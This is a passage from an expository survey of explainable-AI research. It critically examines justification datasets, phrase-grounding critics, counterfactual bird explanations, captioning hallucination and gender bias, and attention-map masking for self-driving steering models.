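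An earlier round of judging on ACT-X, reported in the 2016 preprint, had the opposite result. The version trained on descriptions got 40.4% and the version trained on explanations got 33.6%. Park and colleagues suggested that the judges preferred sentences that named the activity. Descriptions often do this, but the annotators who wrote explanations were told not to. If that is right, some judges were rewarding sentences that repeated the label without giving a reason for it.

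The benefit of attention also depends on the dataset. It is large for activities in every comparison. On the smaller 2016 version of VQA-X, the system without an explanation map did slightly better with the judges than the full system, at 43.2% against 41.6%. In 2018 the full system led by five points. With 1,000 items per version, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points if the ratings are independent, so the lead is probably real but not overwhelming.

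The 45.1% figure is impressive for a network that writes its own sentences, but it would be easier to interpret if the judges had also compared one person's explanation with another's. Each test item has three human explanations, so this comparison was possible, but the paper doesn't report one. The ratings also cover only correct answers, and they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Two maps that highlight different regions

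To test the highlighting, Park and colleagues used two measures to compare both attention maps with the regions that people had outlined. The first, rank correlation, is how closely two maps agree when their 196 grid cells are ranked by weight, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. The second, earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one map into the other, as if the weight were a pile of soil, so a lower number is better.

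| Map | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random point | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 6.71 | 6.59 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 0.0003 | −0.0001 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Answering map | 0.2211 | 0.0104 | 2.77 | 4.78 |
| Explanation map | 0.3423 | 0.3933 | 2.64 | 2.54 |

The explanation map agrees better with people on every measure. The researchers concluded that learning to write explanations improves pointing. This is plausible, because giving weight to the vegetables in an image helps a model predict a human sentence about them.

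The same result is a reason for caution about using the explanation map to learn how the system reached its answer. The two maps score differently, so the system must weight the regions differently when it answers and when it explains. A user shown only the explanation map sees the one that fits human judgement better, but that map played no part in choosing the answer. The gap between the scores is widest for activities, where the answering map's ranking has almost no relation to the human one.

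The rank correlation of 0.0104 does not prove that the activity classifier ignored the evidence. In the preprint, Park and colleagues described the answering map for activities as "highly focused and peaky", meaning that a few cells held most of the weight. Rank correlation compares the order of all 196 cells, including the many with almost no weight, so it can be close to zero even when the few important cells are in the right place. The preprint also used weighted overlap, which is higher when a map puts more of its weight on cells that people chose. The answering map for activities scored 20.74 on this measure and the explanation map 4.30, compared with 2.11 for a map with equal weight everywhere.

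In the 2016 results, the answering map was closer to the human choices than the explanation map in six of eight comparisons, less close in one and tied in one. The comparisons covered two datasets, two measures and two kinds of human marking. Annotators chose up to four cells of a grid, once after seeing the answer and once after also reading the human explanation. The researchers later changed the data, the marking method and one of the measures, so it is hard to say which change reversed the result. It is safer to conclude that the two maps differ than that one of them reliably agrees better with people.

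The group's account of the maps changed as well. In 2016 they displayed both the answering map and the explanation map, and wrote that attention made it possible to "introspect" the model, because the model ignores features with little or no weight. This argument has some merit for the answering map, where a cell with no weight adds nothing to the sum behind the answer, although neighbouring cells may carry some information about the same part of the picture. It does not apply to the explanation map. In *Attentive Explanations*, a short version of the work, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2017) suggested that answering maps could help with understanding and debugging a model but were not necessarily the best evidence to show people. In the 2018 paper, only the explanation map is the system's "visual pointing", and the answering map is a baseline it is compared with.

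### Guessing whether the system was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise the system's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph, the question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer. They had to guess whether the system had answered correctly. It had done so in half the cases.

| What participants received | VQA-X | ACT-X |
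|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Explanation from the version trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation from the version without attention | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Explanation from the full system | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The improvement is large, especially for activities, but participants could achieve it without learning anything about how the system worked, because the generator writes its explanation for the answer the system picked. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a man looks happy, the correct answer is no, and the explanation is "because he has a smile on his face". A reader can infer that the system must have answered yes and was wrong. Likewise, if the correct activity is painting inside a house and the explanation mentions "pushing a vacuum cleaner", the system presumably answered "vacuuming".

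Nearly all participants would have been right nearly every time if the researchers had simply shown them the system's answer. Including that condition would have shown how much of the improvement came from revealing the prediction. Even without it, the results fit well with the interpretation that much of the improvement came from this. Explanations for activities tend to mention equipment that identifies the activity, and the improvement there was 29 points. On VQA-X it was 12.5 points, and some explanations there reveal little about the answer. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the system gave the reason "because he is riding a wave", which fits yes and no equally well. Descriptions also raised participants' accuracy, from 51.5% to 72.5%, even though judges seldom thought them as good as human reasons for an activity.

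The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The paper's main text does not give the number of guesses, but all eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 guesses per condition. On VQA-X, the full system's 3.5-point lead over the version trained on descriptions would then be less than one standard error.

Other evidence shows how closely the sentences follow the predicted answer. When the generator received the predicted answer instead of the correct one, its CIDEr score fell from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X, but only from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X. Park and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the answering model and the generator are consistent, which is true in the sense that the sentence fits the answer. The sentence can even include an object that isn't in the image. After the system mistook a cello player for a guitarist, the explanation described her as "strumming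 a guitar".

### The case for explaining mistakes this way

Park and colleagues thought such explanations could help people who know nothing about deep networks make sense of a prediction, though they stressed that the sentences do not fully explain a network's inner workings. This argument does not depend on faithfulness. In one example from the preprint, the system answered incorrectly when asked whether to stop or go, and gave the reason "Because the light is green", which the researchers took to suggest that it had mistaken a red light for a green one. In another, it labelled a motor scooter as bicycling and described a man riding a bicycle.

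I find the practical half of this convincing. A passenger can't check a bare "go", but given the reason "because the light is green", they can look at the light and see that it is red.

 

The inference about what went wrong inside the network is weaker. The answering model might have misread the colour or learned that "go" is the more common answer to such questions. In both cases, the generator would receive "go" and could write the same sentence.

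By 2018, Park and colleagues had conceded that justifications would not necessarily help an engineer debug a system. But they argued that answering "why would one say this is an image of a calico cat" is as basic a problem for AI as recognising the cat. They compared their system's output to one person explaining another person's actions, called it a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", and said that first-person and third-person explanations are both valuable.

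"Multimodal Explanations: Justifying Decisions and Pointing to the Evidence" (2018) argued that sentences and highlighted regions make up for each other's weaknesses. A highlighted region can make it easy to see that a surfer is leaning forward, a detail missing from a sentence about him riding a wave. For the question "Is it cloudy?", the sentence "the sky is clear blue and there are no clouds" justifies the answer much better than highlighted patches of sky do.

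*Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable To A Human?* (Parikh, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) tested whether existing explanations helped people predict a VQA model's answers and failures. The researchers were surprised to find that the explanations did not help, although approaches that involved people while treating the model as a black box did.

### Later uses of the datasets

VQA-X and ACT-X outlasted the system released with them. XAITK's *Datasets with multimodal explanations* recommends them as a benchmark for the "correctness" of generated explanations, which can only mean agreement with the explanations people wrote and the image regions they outlined.

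*ILLUME* (2022) split the VQA-X validation set at random into new validation and test sets because the original test set was not public at the time. Scores from different papers may therefore come from different images. *ILLUME* also turned ACT-X into a question-answering task by adding questions such as "What is the person doing?".

Papers also differ in which explanations they score. *NLX-GPT* (2022) distinguishes scoring all explanations, as in the Berkeley work, from scoring only those that accompany a correct answer. A sentence that fits a wrong answer will usually differ from the human reason for the right one, so when all explanations are scored, a low score can result from either a wrong answer or a poor explanation.

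Some later projects changed the design. *ChartQA-X* (2025), on questions about charts, criticised an earlier method for disconnecting answering from explaining, and trained one model to do both. Others used VQA-X to try to make explanations more faithful. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, 2022) replaced human reasons with sentences generated from complete records of the objects in computer-made scenes. Those reference explanations are correct by construction and contain the information needed to answer the question, although a network could still reach the same answer another way.

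## Checking each phrase of an explanation against the image

Neither the bird generator nor the question-answering system checked its sentences against the photograph. In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues criticized both systems because their text was convincing but nothing ensured that the features it mentioned were present. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) had already shown an example in which the 2016 generator gave a pigeon guillemot, a black seabird, an orange beak, although the beak in the photograph was black.

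The researchers worried that users would stop trusting a system that described features missing from the image. They kept the 2016 generator and added a second stage, which picks one sentence out of many based on how well its phrases match the image.

### From a hundred sentences to one

For each photograph, the generator samples 100 sentences from its own word probabilities. The sentences vary, so some may mention a red beak and others a black one.

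A program then extracts phrases from each sentence. It labels each word's part of speech and keeps adjectives followed by a noun ("red and orange head") and nouns followed by a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled"). For example, it extracts "red bird", "red beak" and "black face" from "This red bird has a red beak and a black face".

The next step is grounding, which means locating the image region that a phrase refers to. The researchers used an existing grounding model trained on Visual Genome, a large general collection of labelled images, rather than on the bird photographs. The model proposes a set of boxes in the image, compares the phrase with the visual features of each box, and returns the best match with a score.

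Averaging these scores is the simplest way to rank the sentences, but scores for different phrases are hard to compare. A belly has vaguer edges than an eye, so a correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye". An average also ignores whether the phrases contradict each other. When the researchers ranked sentences this way, one that came first described a black bird "with a white eye and a red eye". The box around the eye was accurate, but the two phrases could not both be true.

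They therefore trained another network, the phrase-critic, to give the whole set of phrases a single relevance score, $S_r$. For each phrase, its input is the words, the visual features of the box and the grounding score. An LSTM processes the phrases in order, and two more layers turn its output into $S_r$. For a photograph of a cardinal, the sentence with "red beak" scored 2.05, and the same sentence with "black beak" scored 1.02.

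The critic receives only phrases, so it can't detect clumsy writing. If a bird had a long neck and a red beak, "a bird with a long neck, long neck, and red beak" would score well. To prevent this, the system first drops every sentence whose log-probability under the generator is not above −5, and then picks the sentence with the highest critic score:

$$S = \mathbb{1}\big(\log P(w) > -5\big)\, S_r$$

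The first factor is 1 for a sentence that passes and 0 for one that fails. (Taken literally, the formula would rank a failed sentence, with a score of 0, above a passing sentence with a negative score. The paper's text makes clear that failed sentences are out.)

If the logarithm is the natural one, a sentence needs a probability of more than about 0.7% to pass. A twelve-word sentence would then need a typical probability of about 0.66 per word, which is high, so the critic is probably choosing among fairly stock phrasings.

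In most of the published examples, the sentence presented as the system's choice is the one with the highest score. In the example of a common raven, however, that sentence scored −9.87, lower than the −8.94 for the generator's most probable sentence. The paper does not explain this exception.

### Training the critic on altered sentences

The researchers needed both true and false sentences to train the critic. They used human descriptions of each photograph as the true sentences. They first considered using descriptions of other photographs as the false ones, but these were often too different for the critic to learn much from, or so similar that they were true of both birds.

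The researchers flipped attributes by changing a colour, size or object in a human-written sentence and leaving the rest alone. "Red head" might become "black head", and "yellow belly" "yellow beak". They made ten such sentences for each image.

This method assumes that attributes exclude each other, so that a bird with a black beak cannot also have a red one. The assumption is usually safe for colours but less so for body parts. A bird with a yellow belly may well have a yellow beak too, and the critic would then train on a true sentence marked as false.

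The critic learns from pairs. If $S^p$ is its score for the true sentence and $S^n$ its score for the altered one, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S^n - S^p + 1).$$

Suppose the true sentence scores 0.9 and the altered one 0.4. The loss is $0.4 - 0.9 + 1 = 0.5$. The true sentence already scores higher, but only by 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until they differ by 1. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.5. The two cardinal sentences differ by 1.03, so a pair like that would add nothing to the loss.

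The loss depends only on differences between scores, so no particular score shows that a sentence is true. The system prints the highest-scoring sentence that passes the fluency test, even if all the sentences that pass contain mistakes.

The critic also receives neither the species name nor the classifier's scores. Its visual evidence comes from boxes that the grounding model selected, and that model was not used to classify the bird.

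### How many sentences were true

Hendricks and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 random test images. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether they could see each phrase in the photograph, and a phrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers agreed. A sentence counted as correct only if all its phrases did. The paper's table and text give slightly different figures for whole sentences, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

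| How the system chose the sentence | Correct phrases | Correct sentences (paper's table) | Correct sentences (paper's text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability under the 2016 generator | 76.64% | 52.10% | 51.49% |
| Highest average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% | 47.74% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% | 59.67% |

The critic improved whole sentences by eight to ten points, far too much to be chance with 2,000 images. It improved phrases by only 1.3 points, which is less than two standard errors if each sentence contains two or three phrases. An earlier check by Hendricks and colleagues, on 100 images, found a bigger gap, with 85% of attributes correct for the critic and 79% for the baseline.

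Sentence accuracy improved surprisingly far given that phrase accuracy hardly improved. If mistakes fell at random, the baseline's two figures would imply about two and a half phrases per sentence. At that length, the critic's phrase accuracy would make about 54% of its sentences wholly correct, well below the reported 62%. The critic's mistakes may be concentrated in fewer sentences, and the researchers suggest that it did better on whole sentences because its training compared whole sentences. It may also have favoured sentences with fewer phrases, which are easier to get entirely right, but the paper does not report how many phrases the sentences contained.

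In any case, nearly four in ten of the critic's sentences still contained a phrase that failed the workers' check.

The boxes can help a reader find such mistakes. Workers rated explanations with boxes as more informative 41.9% of the time and as equally informative 49.3% of the time. To check where the boxes fell, the researchers used points that the CUB dataset marks on each bird's body. For sentences chosen by the critic, the beak box contained the marked point 95.88% of the time. The eye box did so only 56.72% of the time, compared with 60.78% for sentences chosen by average grounding score. For heads, the figures were 74.06% with the critic and 60.60% with the average score. Since the same grounding model drew all the boxes, the critic must have improved the head result by choosing phrases that were easier to locate.

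In one published failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system located the beak correctly but described it as red. Hendricks and colleagues reasonably guessed that the fruit caused the error, and a user who saw the box around the beak could easily guess the same. The box therefore helps diagnose an error in the system that wrote and checked the sentence, but the fruit may not have confused the classifier.

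### Finding one wrong word in a caption

The researchers also tried the critic on captions of everyday photographs. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) had taken human captions and replaced one noun in each with a related but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced a noun only if more than one person had mentioned the object, and the new noun never named an object labelled in the image. From the possible false captions for each image, they kept the one that an existing captioning network was least able to tell from a real caption.

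The dataset has three tasks: deciding whether a caption is correct, finding the wrong word, and replacing it with the right one. Hendricks and colleagues retrained the critic on it to separate correct captions from false ones. To find the wrong word, they removed one word at a time and picked the word whose removal raised the critic's score the most. To correct it, they tried each possible replacement and kept the one with the highest score.

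| System | Caption right or wrong? | Find the wrong word | Correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.00% | 23.25% | 1.38% |
| Best earlier result on each task | 64.14% | 38.79% | 22.16% |
| Grounding model alone | 56.68% | 39.80% | 8.80% |
| Phrase-critic | 87.00% | 73.72% | 49.60% |

People still did better. The majority vote of three annotators was correct for 92.89% of a sample of captions, and they identified the incorrect word in 97% of the false captions they had recognised.

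These big improvements may owe less to the image than they seem to. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words of the captions, without word order or images. It reached 89.33% on the first task, slightly above the phrase-critic. They found that the swapped word had influenced the classifier most 96.56% of the time.

Some of the false captions show how this is possible. One describes a girl "riding a glove", a mistake readers can spot without the photograph. Shekhar and colleagues had reported that a text-only network scored just 55.62%, and took this as evidence that the wording held few clues to the errors. According to Madhyastha and colleagues, Shekhar's group later acknowledged the bias and began work on a fix.

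The phrase-critic also receives the words, and it was trained on the same kind of false captions. Hendricks and colleagues attribute its large lead over the grounding model to the critic learning how to use that model's output. Part of the lead could equally come from the critic learning which words look out of place. They report no results for a critic without the image, so the size of that part is hard to judge.

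### Explaining why a bird is not another species

The phrase-critic can also produce what the group called counterfactual explanations, which name a feature of another class that is missing from the image. For example, a cardinal "is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings". Hendricks, Hu and colleagues developed the idea in a 2018 workshop paper, *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*.

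To choose the other species, the system searches for the most similar photograph of a different species, using features from near the end of an image network. The 2016 generator then writes explanations for photographs of that species, and the system extracts their phrases as candidates. The critic scores each candidate against the original photograph. A set of grammatical rules then turns the lowest-scoring phrase, which seems most clearly absent, into a negative sentence.

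A counterfactual sentence can be more useful than an ordinary explanation. The 2016 generator described a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak, which would also fit the common yellowthroat in the comparison photograph. The counterfactual sentence, that the warbler lacks a black face, lets a reader tell the birds apart at once.

Nobody had written reference sentences of this kind, so the researchers devised two measures. The first, phrase error, is how often human descriptions of the photograph mention the feature that the system labels as absent. Picking a candidate phrase at random gave an error of 16.26%. The error fell to 8.99% with a network trained to predict whether a phrase fits an image, and to 7.37% with the phrase-critic. The real error rates are probably higher, because people leave out much of what they see.

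For the second measure, they dropped the "not" and added the phrase to the ordinary explanation, as in "a red bird with a red beak and green feathers". They then gave the result to the 2016 sentence classifier, which predicts the species from text. A phrase that suggests another species should make the prediction less accurate. Accuracy fell from 54.38% to 36.62% with the critic's phrases and to 39.54% with random ones, so most of the drop came from adding any phrase typical of the other species. The critic's selection contributed about three points.

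Neither measure involves the image classifier. The usual way to support a counterfactual claim about a classifier is to change the image and run the classifier again. Hendricks and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because changing only the colour of a wing in a natural photograph was difficult, and earlier methods mostly made small changes that people could not see. They also stated that their text was "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network".

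The word "counterfactual" can still mislead. The workshop paper's abstract describes missing evidence that might contribute to a different classification if it were present. But nobody knows whether black wings would have made the classifier call the cardinal a scarlet tanager. It might have relied on the shape of the beak instead. The fuller 2018 paper has another wording, closer to what the system can support: if the bird had belonged to the other species, it would have had a certain kind of bill. This is a claim about birds that a field guide could confirm.

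The system picks the comparison species because one of its photographs is similar to the image being explained. It does not use the classifier's scores for the 200 species, so the comparison species may not be one that the classifier nearly chose.

### Captions that follow the context

Two other studies from 2018, by overlapping groups of researchers, found similar mistakes in ordinary captions. The first, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), counted how often captioning systems mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Its measure, CHAIR, covers 80 kinds of object and compares those in a caption with those that people had labelled or mentioned for the same image. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test set included an absent object.

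Nearly every system wrongly mentioned dining tables more than any other object, often after words like "sitting" or "on top of". To investigate the cause, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a system described a plate of broccoli "and a fork", although there was no fork. The word-only model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, while "fork" was not among the image model's predictions. Among several versions of one captioning system, the mistakes of those that mentioned more absent objects agreed more with the word-only model's predictions.

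Reference-based scores did not reliably penalise these inventions. A caption that described a woman on a phone as "sitting on a bench", when the image had no bench, scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while an accurate caption scored 0.54. Extra training that rewarded high CIDEr scores raised the TopDown system's score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 8.4% to 13.6%. With the same kind of training, that share rose less in two other systems with attention and did not rise in two without it. The bird generator's text-only reward carried a similar risk.

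CHAIR outlasted the captioning systems it was designed for. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses it with models that write long descriptions on request.

The second study, *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), examined the words "man" and "woman". Captioning systems can pick these words from the surroundings, for instance by writing "man" for anyone on a snowboard. The researchers found wrong words chosen this way, but also correct words based on the wrong part of the picture. They considered a correct word unacceptable if the system had not based it on the person.

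The Equalizer model has two additional training signals. The first covers the person in each training image with a plain patch and penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The second applies when the person is visible. If the human caption contains "woman", the penalty is roughly the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman". With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is only 0.4, so the model can still write "person" when it is unsure.

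Equalizer lowered the error rate from 12.83% to 7.02%, and from 19.30% to 8.10% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the improvement was for women. The baseline used a male word for 34.11% of them, and Equalizer did so for 12.99%. But Equalizer also used neutral words more often for everyone, and the share of men it described with a male word fell from 75.05% to 59.02%.

Burns and colleagues then tested which parts of the image the words depended on. They blanked out one square of the image at a time, ran the captioning network again, and recorded how much the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. They counted a hit if the square that caused the largest fall lay on the person. For images of men, hits rose from 40.4% with the baseline to 51.1% with Equalizer. A second method, based on the network's gradients, showed a similar improvement. Equalizer therefore relied more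 on the person, though in about half the images of men the most important square was still somewhere else. When the researchers covered the people completely, Equalizer produced male words about twice as often as female ones, so it still used context.

This is the kind of test that the bird papers lacked.

### True of the image or faithful to the classifier

Researchers sometimes call a caption faithful if it is true of the picture. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) uses the word this way in its title, and it uses CHAIR to count objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. An explanation can be true of the picture without being faithful to the classifier, and vice versa.

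A true sentence about a red eye was unfaithful to the imagined grebe classifier because the classifier relied on the water. A false sentence can also be close to faithful. Suppose a classifier identifies cardinals partly by a red beak, and it is given a photograph of a black-beaked bird holding a red berry. The berry raises the score for "cardinal" just as a red beak would. "Because it has a red beak" is then false of this bird but close to a correct description of what happened in the classifier.

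A perfect phrase-critic would reject that sentence in favour of one that was true of the bird. This is the right choice for a user who wants an accurate description, but it removes the sentence that is more informative for a user who wants to know why the classifier made a mistake.

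## Finding the image regions that change a driving model's steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict steering from dashboard video and drew its attention map over each frame. They then masked the highlighted regions one at a time to find out which ones affected the predicted steering. Their system outputs highlighted regions but no sentences. A year later, Burns and colleagues ran a similar test on captioned photographs by blanking out squares of the images.

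Kim and Canny had good reason to expect an attention map to highlight too much. Road signs often stand among trees and bushes, so a network that detects signs has to give some weight to foliage before its later layers can rule out a sign there. The map would then highlight bushes that had no effect on the steering.

### Predicting the steering

The network shrinks each frame to 80 by 160 pixels, and five convolutional layers turn it into a 10 by 20 grid of regions with 64 features each. The network scores each region using its features and an LSTM's summary of earlier frames, and a softmax turns the 200 scores into attention weights.

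Attention networks usually multiply each region's features by a weight and add up the results. Kim and Canny kept their model's 200 results separate because a sum discards the regions' positions, and a car on the left may require different steering than a car on the right. They wrote in the preprint that this change significantly improved accuracy, but their results table does not include a version that uses the sum.

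The output is the inverse of the turning radius, which is 0 on a straight road and 0.02 on a curve with a radius of 50 metres. The researchers preferred this to the steering angle because the angle needed for a given curve depends on the car. They trained the network on sequences of 20 frames to match the curve that the human driver had followed, with a second term meant to spread the attention over more of the image:

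$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} |u_t - \hat{u}_t| + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{200} \Big(1 - \sum_{t=1}^{20} \alpha_{t,i}\Big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the driver's curve in frame $t$, $\hat{u}_t$ is the network's prediction, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight of region $i$. As printed, the second term can't affect training, because the weights in each frame add up to 1 and the term therefore always equals $\lambda(200 - 20) = 180\lambda$. Squaring each bracket would make the term smallest when every region received the same total attention, so the researchers probably left out a square.

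The experiments used about 16 hours of video from California in three datasets. Two were public collections from Comma.ai and Udacity, and the third came from a Hyundai-funded centre at Berkeley (HCE). The table gives the average steering error on test video. The attention column covers three values of $\lambda$.

| Dataset | Video | Roads | No attention, no LSTM | No attention, LSTM | Attention and LSTM |
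|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 7 hours | Highway and urban | 2.54° | 2.58° | 2.44–2.56° |
| HCE | 1 hour | Highway | 1.27° | 1.57° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity | 8 hours | Urban | 4.12° | 4.15° | 4.15–4.19° |

Kim and Canny concluded that attention does not make the predictions worse, and the figures support this. The differences are mostly too small to show that attention helps, especially since the paper reports no repeated training runs.

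The errors themselves are harder to interpret. The attention versions overfitted the Udacity training drives, with an error of 0.49° on the training video, less than an eighth of their error on the test video. The paper also gives no result for a model that always predicts straight ahead, which might do quite well on a highway. Every network in the comparison predicted what a human driver had done in a recording, and none steered a car.

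### Masking one region at a time

The second stage enlarges the attention map to the size of the image and blurs it. The system then draws 500 points at random, with more of them where the weights are high. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and discards stray ones. It treats time as a third dimension, so a cluster can extend over several frames. Kim and Canny call these clusters "blobs".

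For each blob in each frame, the system draws the smallest convex outline around the points. It blacks out the area inside by setting every pixel to zero, then runs the network again. If the prediction barely gets worse, the system removes the blob from the map.

Suppose a driver steers 5.0° to the left on a bend. The network predicts 6.0° from the full image, an error of 1.0°. The map highlights a lane marking, a bush, and a strip of tar that looks like a lane marking.

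| Masked region | New prediction | Error before | Error after | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane marking | 1.5° | 1.0° | 3.5° | +2.5° |
| Bush | 6.1° | 1.0° | 1.1° | +0.1° |
| Strip of tar | 5.2° | 1.0° | 0.2° | −0.8° |

If the system keeps only regions whose removal raises the error by at least 0.5°, it keeps the lane marking and discards the bush. It also discards the tar, even though the tar accounts for most of the network's mistake, because removing it reduces the error.

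It is unclear whether Kim and Canny's filter would discard the tar, because their paper describes the filter in two ways. In the method section, it measures how much masking a blob worsens the prediction, as in this example. But in the introduction, they describe keeping any blob that affects the network's output, which would include the tar, since masking it changes the output by 0.8°. Measuring the change in output is better for explaining mistakes, and it is the only option when a car drives itself, because there is no human steering to compare with.

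The paper is also inconsistent about what the system masks. According to the introduction, it sets a blob's attention weights to zero, but the method section describes blacking out pixels. The second account is more likely, since in the discussion the researchers mention masking features inside the network only as something they might try. Masking features would take less computing, they write, but would make it harder to separate objects such as cars and lane markings.

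Blacking out an object's pixels also tests its effect more cleanly than setting one grid cell's weight to zero, because it removes the object from every cell. Each cell corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels, but the filter sizes imply that its features can depend on a patch more than 50 pixels wide. Setting one cell's weight to zero would therefore leave traces of the object in neighbouring cells.

### How much the filter removed

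The filter removed 62% of the blobs on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE. The paper gives no figure for Udacity and doesn't state how small an effect had to be for a blob to count as spurious. A stricter or looser limit would have changed both percentages.

Kim and colleagues later described this result as "about 60% reduction in 'hot' attention pixels". The percentage matches the one in the original 2017 paper, but that figure is a share of blobs, not pixels. If a map has six blobs of 50 pixels and four of 200, removing the six small ones removes 60% of the blobs but only 27% of the highlighted area. The 2017 paper does not report how much area the filter removed.

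Most of the blobs highlighted by the unfiltered map made little difference to the steering when each was masked alone. Kim and Canny nevertheless list as their first contribution that attention heat maps are suitable "explanations" of the controller. Their experiment better supports showing people the filtered map.

In *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), Kim and Bansal later tried to make attention maps more selective. When they added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network from Waymo, the maps were too vague to make the model easier to interpret. They then obtained sparser maps by combining attention with an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the input the network can use.

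### What masking leaves open

If blacking out a lane marking changes the predicted steering, the network's output is sensitive to that part of the image, but researchers still need to interpret the result carefully.

The training video contained no black polygons. A black patch on a bright road might resemble a shadow or a dark car, and the network might respond to the patch rather than to the loss of what it covered. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, discuss the same problem for language models. Setting a component's output to zero can create internal values that never occur in normal use, so some researchers replace the output with its average instead. Kim and Canny describe only the black mask, but one could also fill the region with the surrounding road surface, or try several fillings and check whether the steering changes in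 the same way each time.

Masking one region at a time can also miss regions that substitute for each other. Suppose the network can follow either the left or the right lane marking. If one is masked, it uses the other, and the steering barely changes. The filter therefore discards both markings, although masking them together might change the prediction a lot. Some of the blobs that Kim and Canny called spurious may be substitutes like these. They could have checked by masking all the discarded blobs at once, but the paper reports no such test.

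The filter also rarely tests areas with low attention, because few of the random points fall there. These areas can still affect the 2017 network's output. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and because the network keeps the regions separate, its later layers can learn to amplify a region with a small weight. The LSTM also starts from a plain average of all the regions in the first frame, before any attention weights apply. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2018 that areas outside the attended region cannot affect the output, which is too strong for this network. Masking some areas that the map did not highlight would have shown how much they affect the output.

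Masking can show which part of an image affected the steering, but not which property of that part mattered. If the network steers differently when the car ahead is blacked out, it may have been responding to the car's position, size or brake lights. To test the brake lights, researchers would have to switch them off in the image and leave the rest of the car unchanged. This limitation matters more when a system explains its decisions in sentences. Masking a traffic light could show that the light affected the output, but not that its colour did, as the explanation "because the light is red" implies.

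### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two years after the driving paper, Jain and Wallace questioned the use of attention maps in language research in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They tested networks that classified texts or answered questions about them. They argued that if attention explained the outputs, removing words with high weights should change the output most. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it was positive but weak, averaging 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the dataset and class, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

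They also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the output the same, and often found them. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste". Moving the attention to other words, including "was", left the prediction at 0.01, so the high weight on "waste" did not show that the word was responsible for the prediction.

These networks read the text with an LSTM before applying attention, and the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into each word's features. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with the effect of removing words. Jain and Wallace place convolutional networks between the two. The driving network is convolutional, so their results are relevant to it but may not fully apply.

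Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 that attention can be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, so a second set of weights with the same output does not discredit the first. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this argument for its own model of legal cases. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments. On some datasets, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets were a poor test of whether attention matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it difficult to train a network to make the same predictions with very different attention.

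Researchers have not settled whether attention identifies the inputs that most affect a network's output, and recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the network and the task. In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026), removing the image regions with the most attention lowered the network's confidence faster than removing random regions. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a network trained on a number theory problem, the input with the largest measured effect received almost no attention. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), the weights of an attention mechanism for detecting fake speech matched the measured effects in one setting (correlation 0.62) but not in another (−0.28, not statistically significant). The attention maps were stable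 in both settings, so stability does not show that a map reflects the measured effects.

Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention is a useful but partial signal, which researchers should test by intervention. Kim and Canny did something close to this in 2017, but their method has to run the network again for every region. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found a less compute-intensive method for language models, which produce many attention maps at once. They removed random parts of the input in a set of training examples and used the effects to learn how much to rely on each map. For new examples, a weighted combination of the maps predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that repeat the removals every time.

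## Explaining a driving model's actions in words

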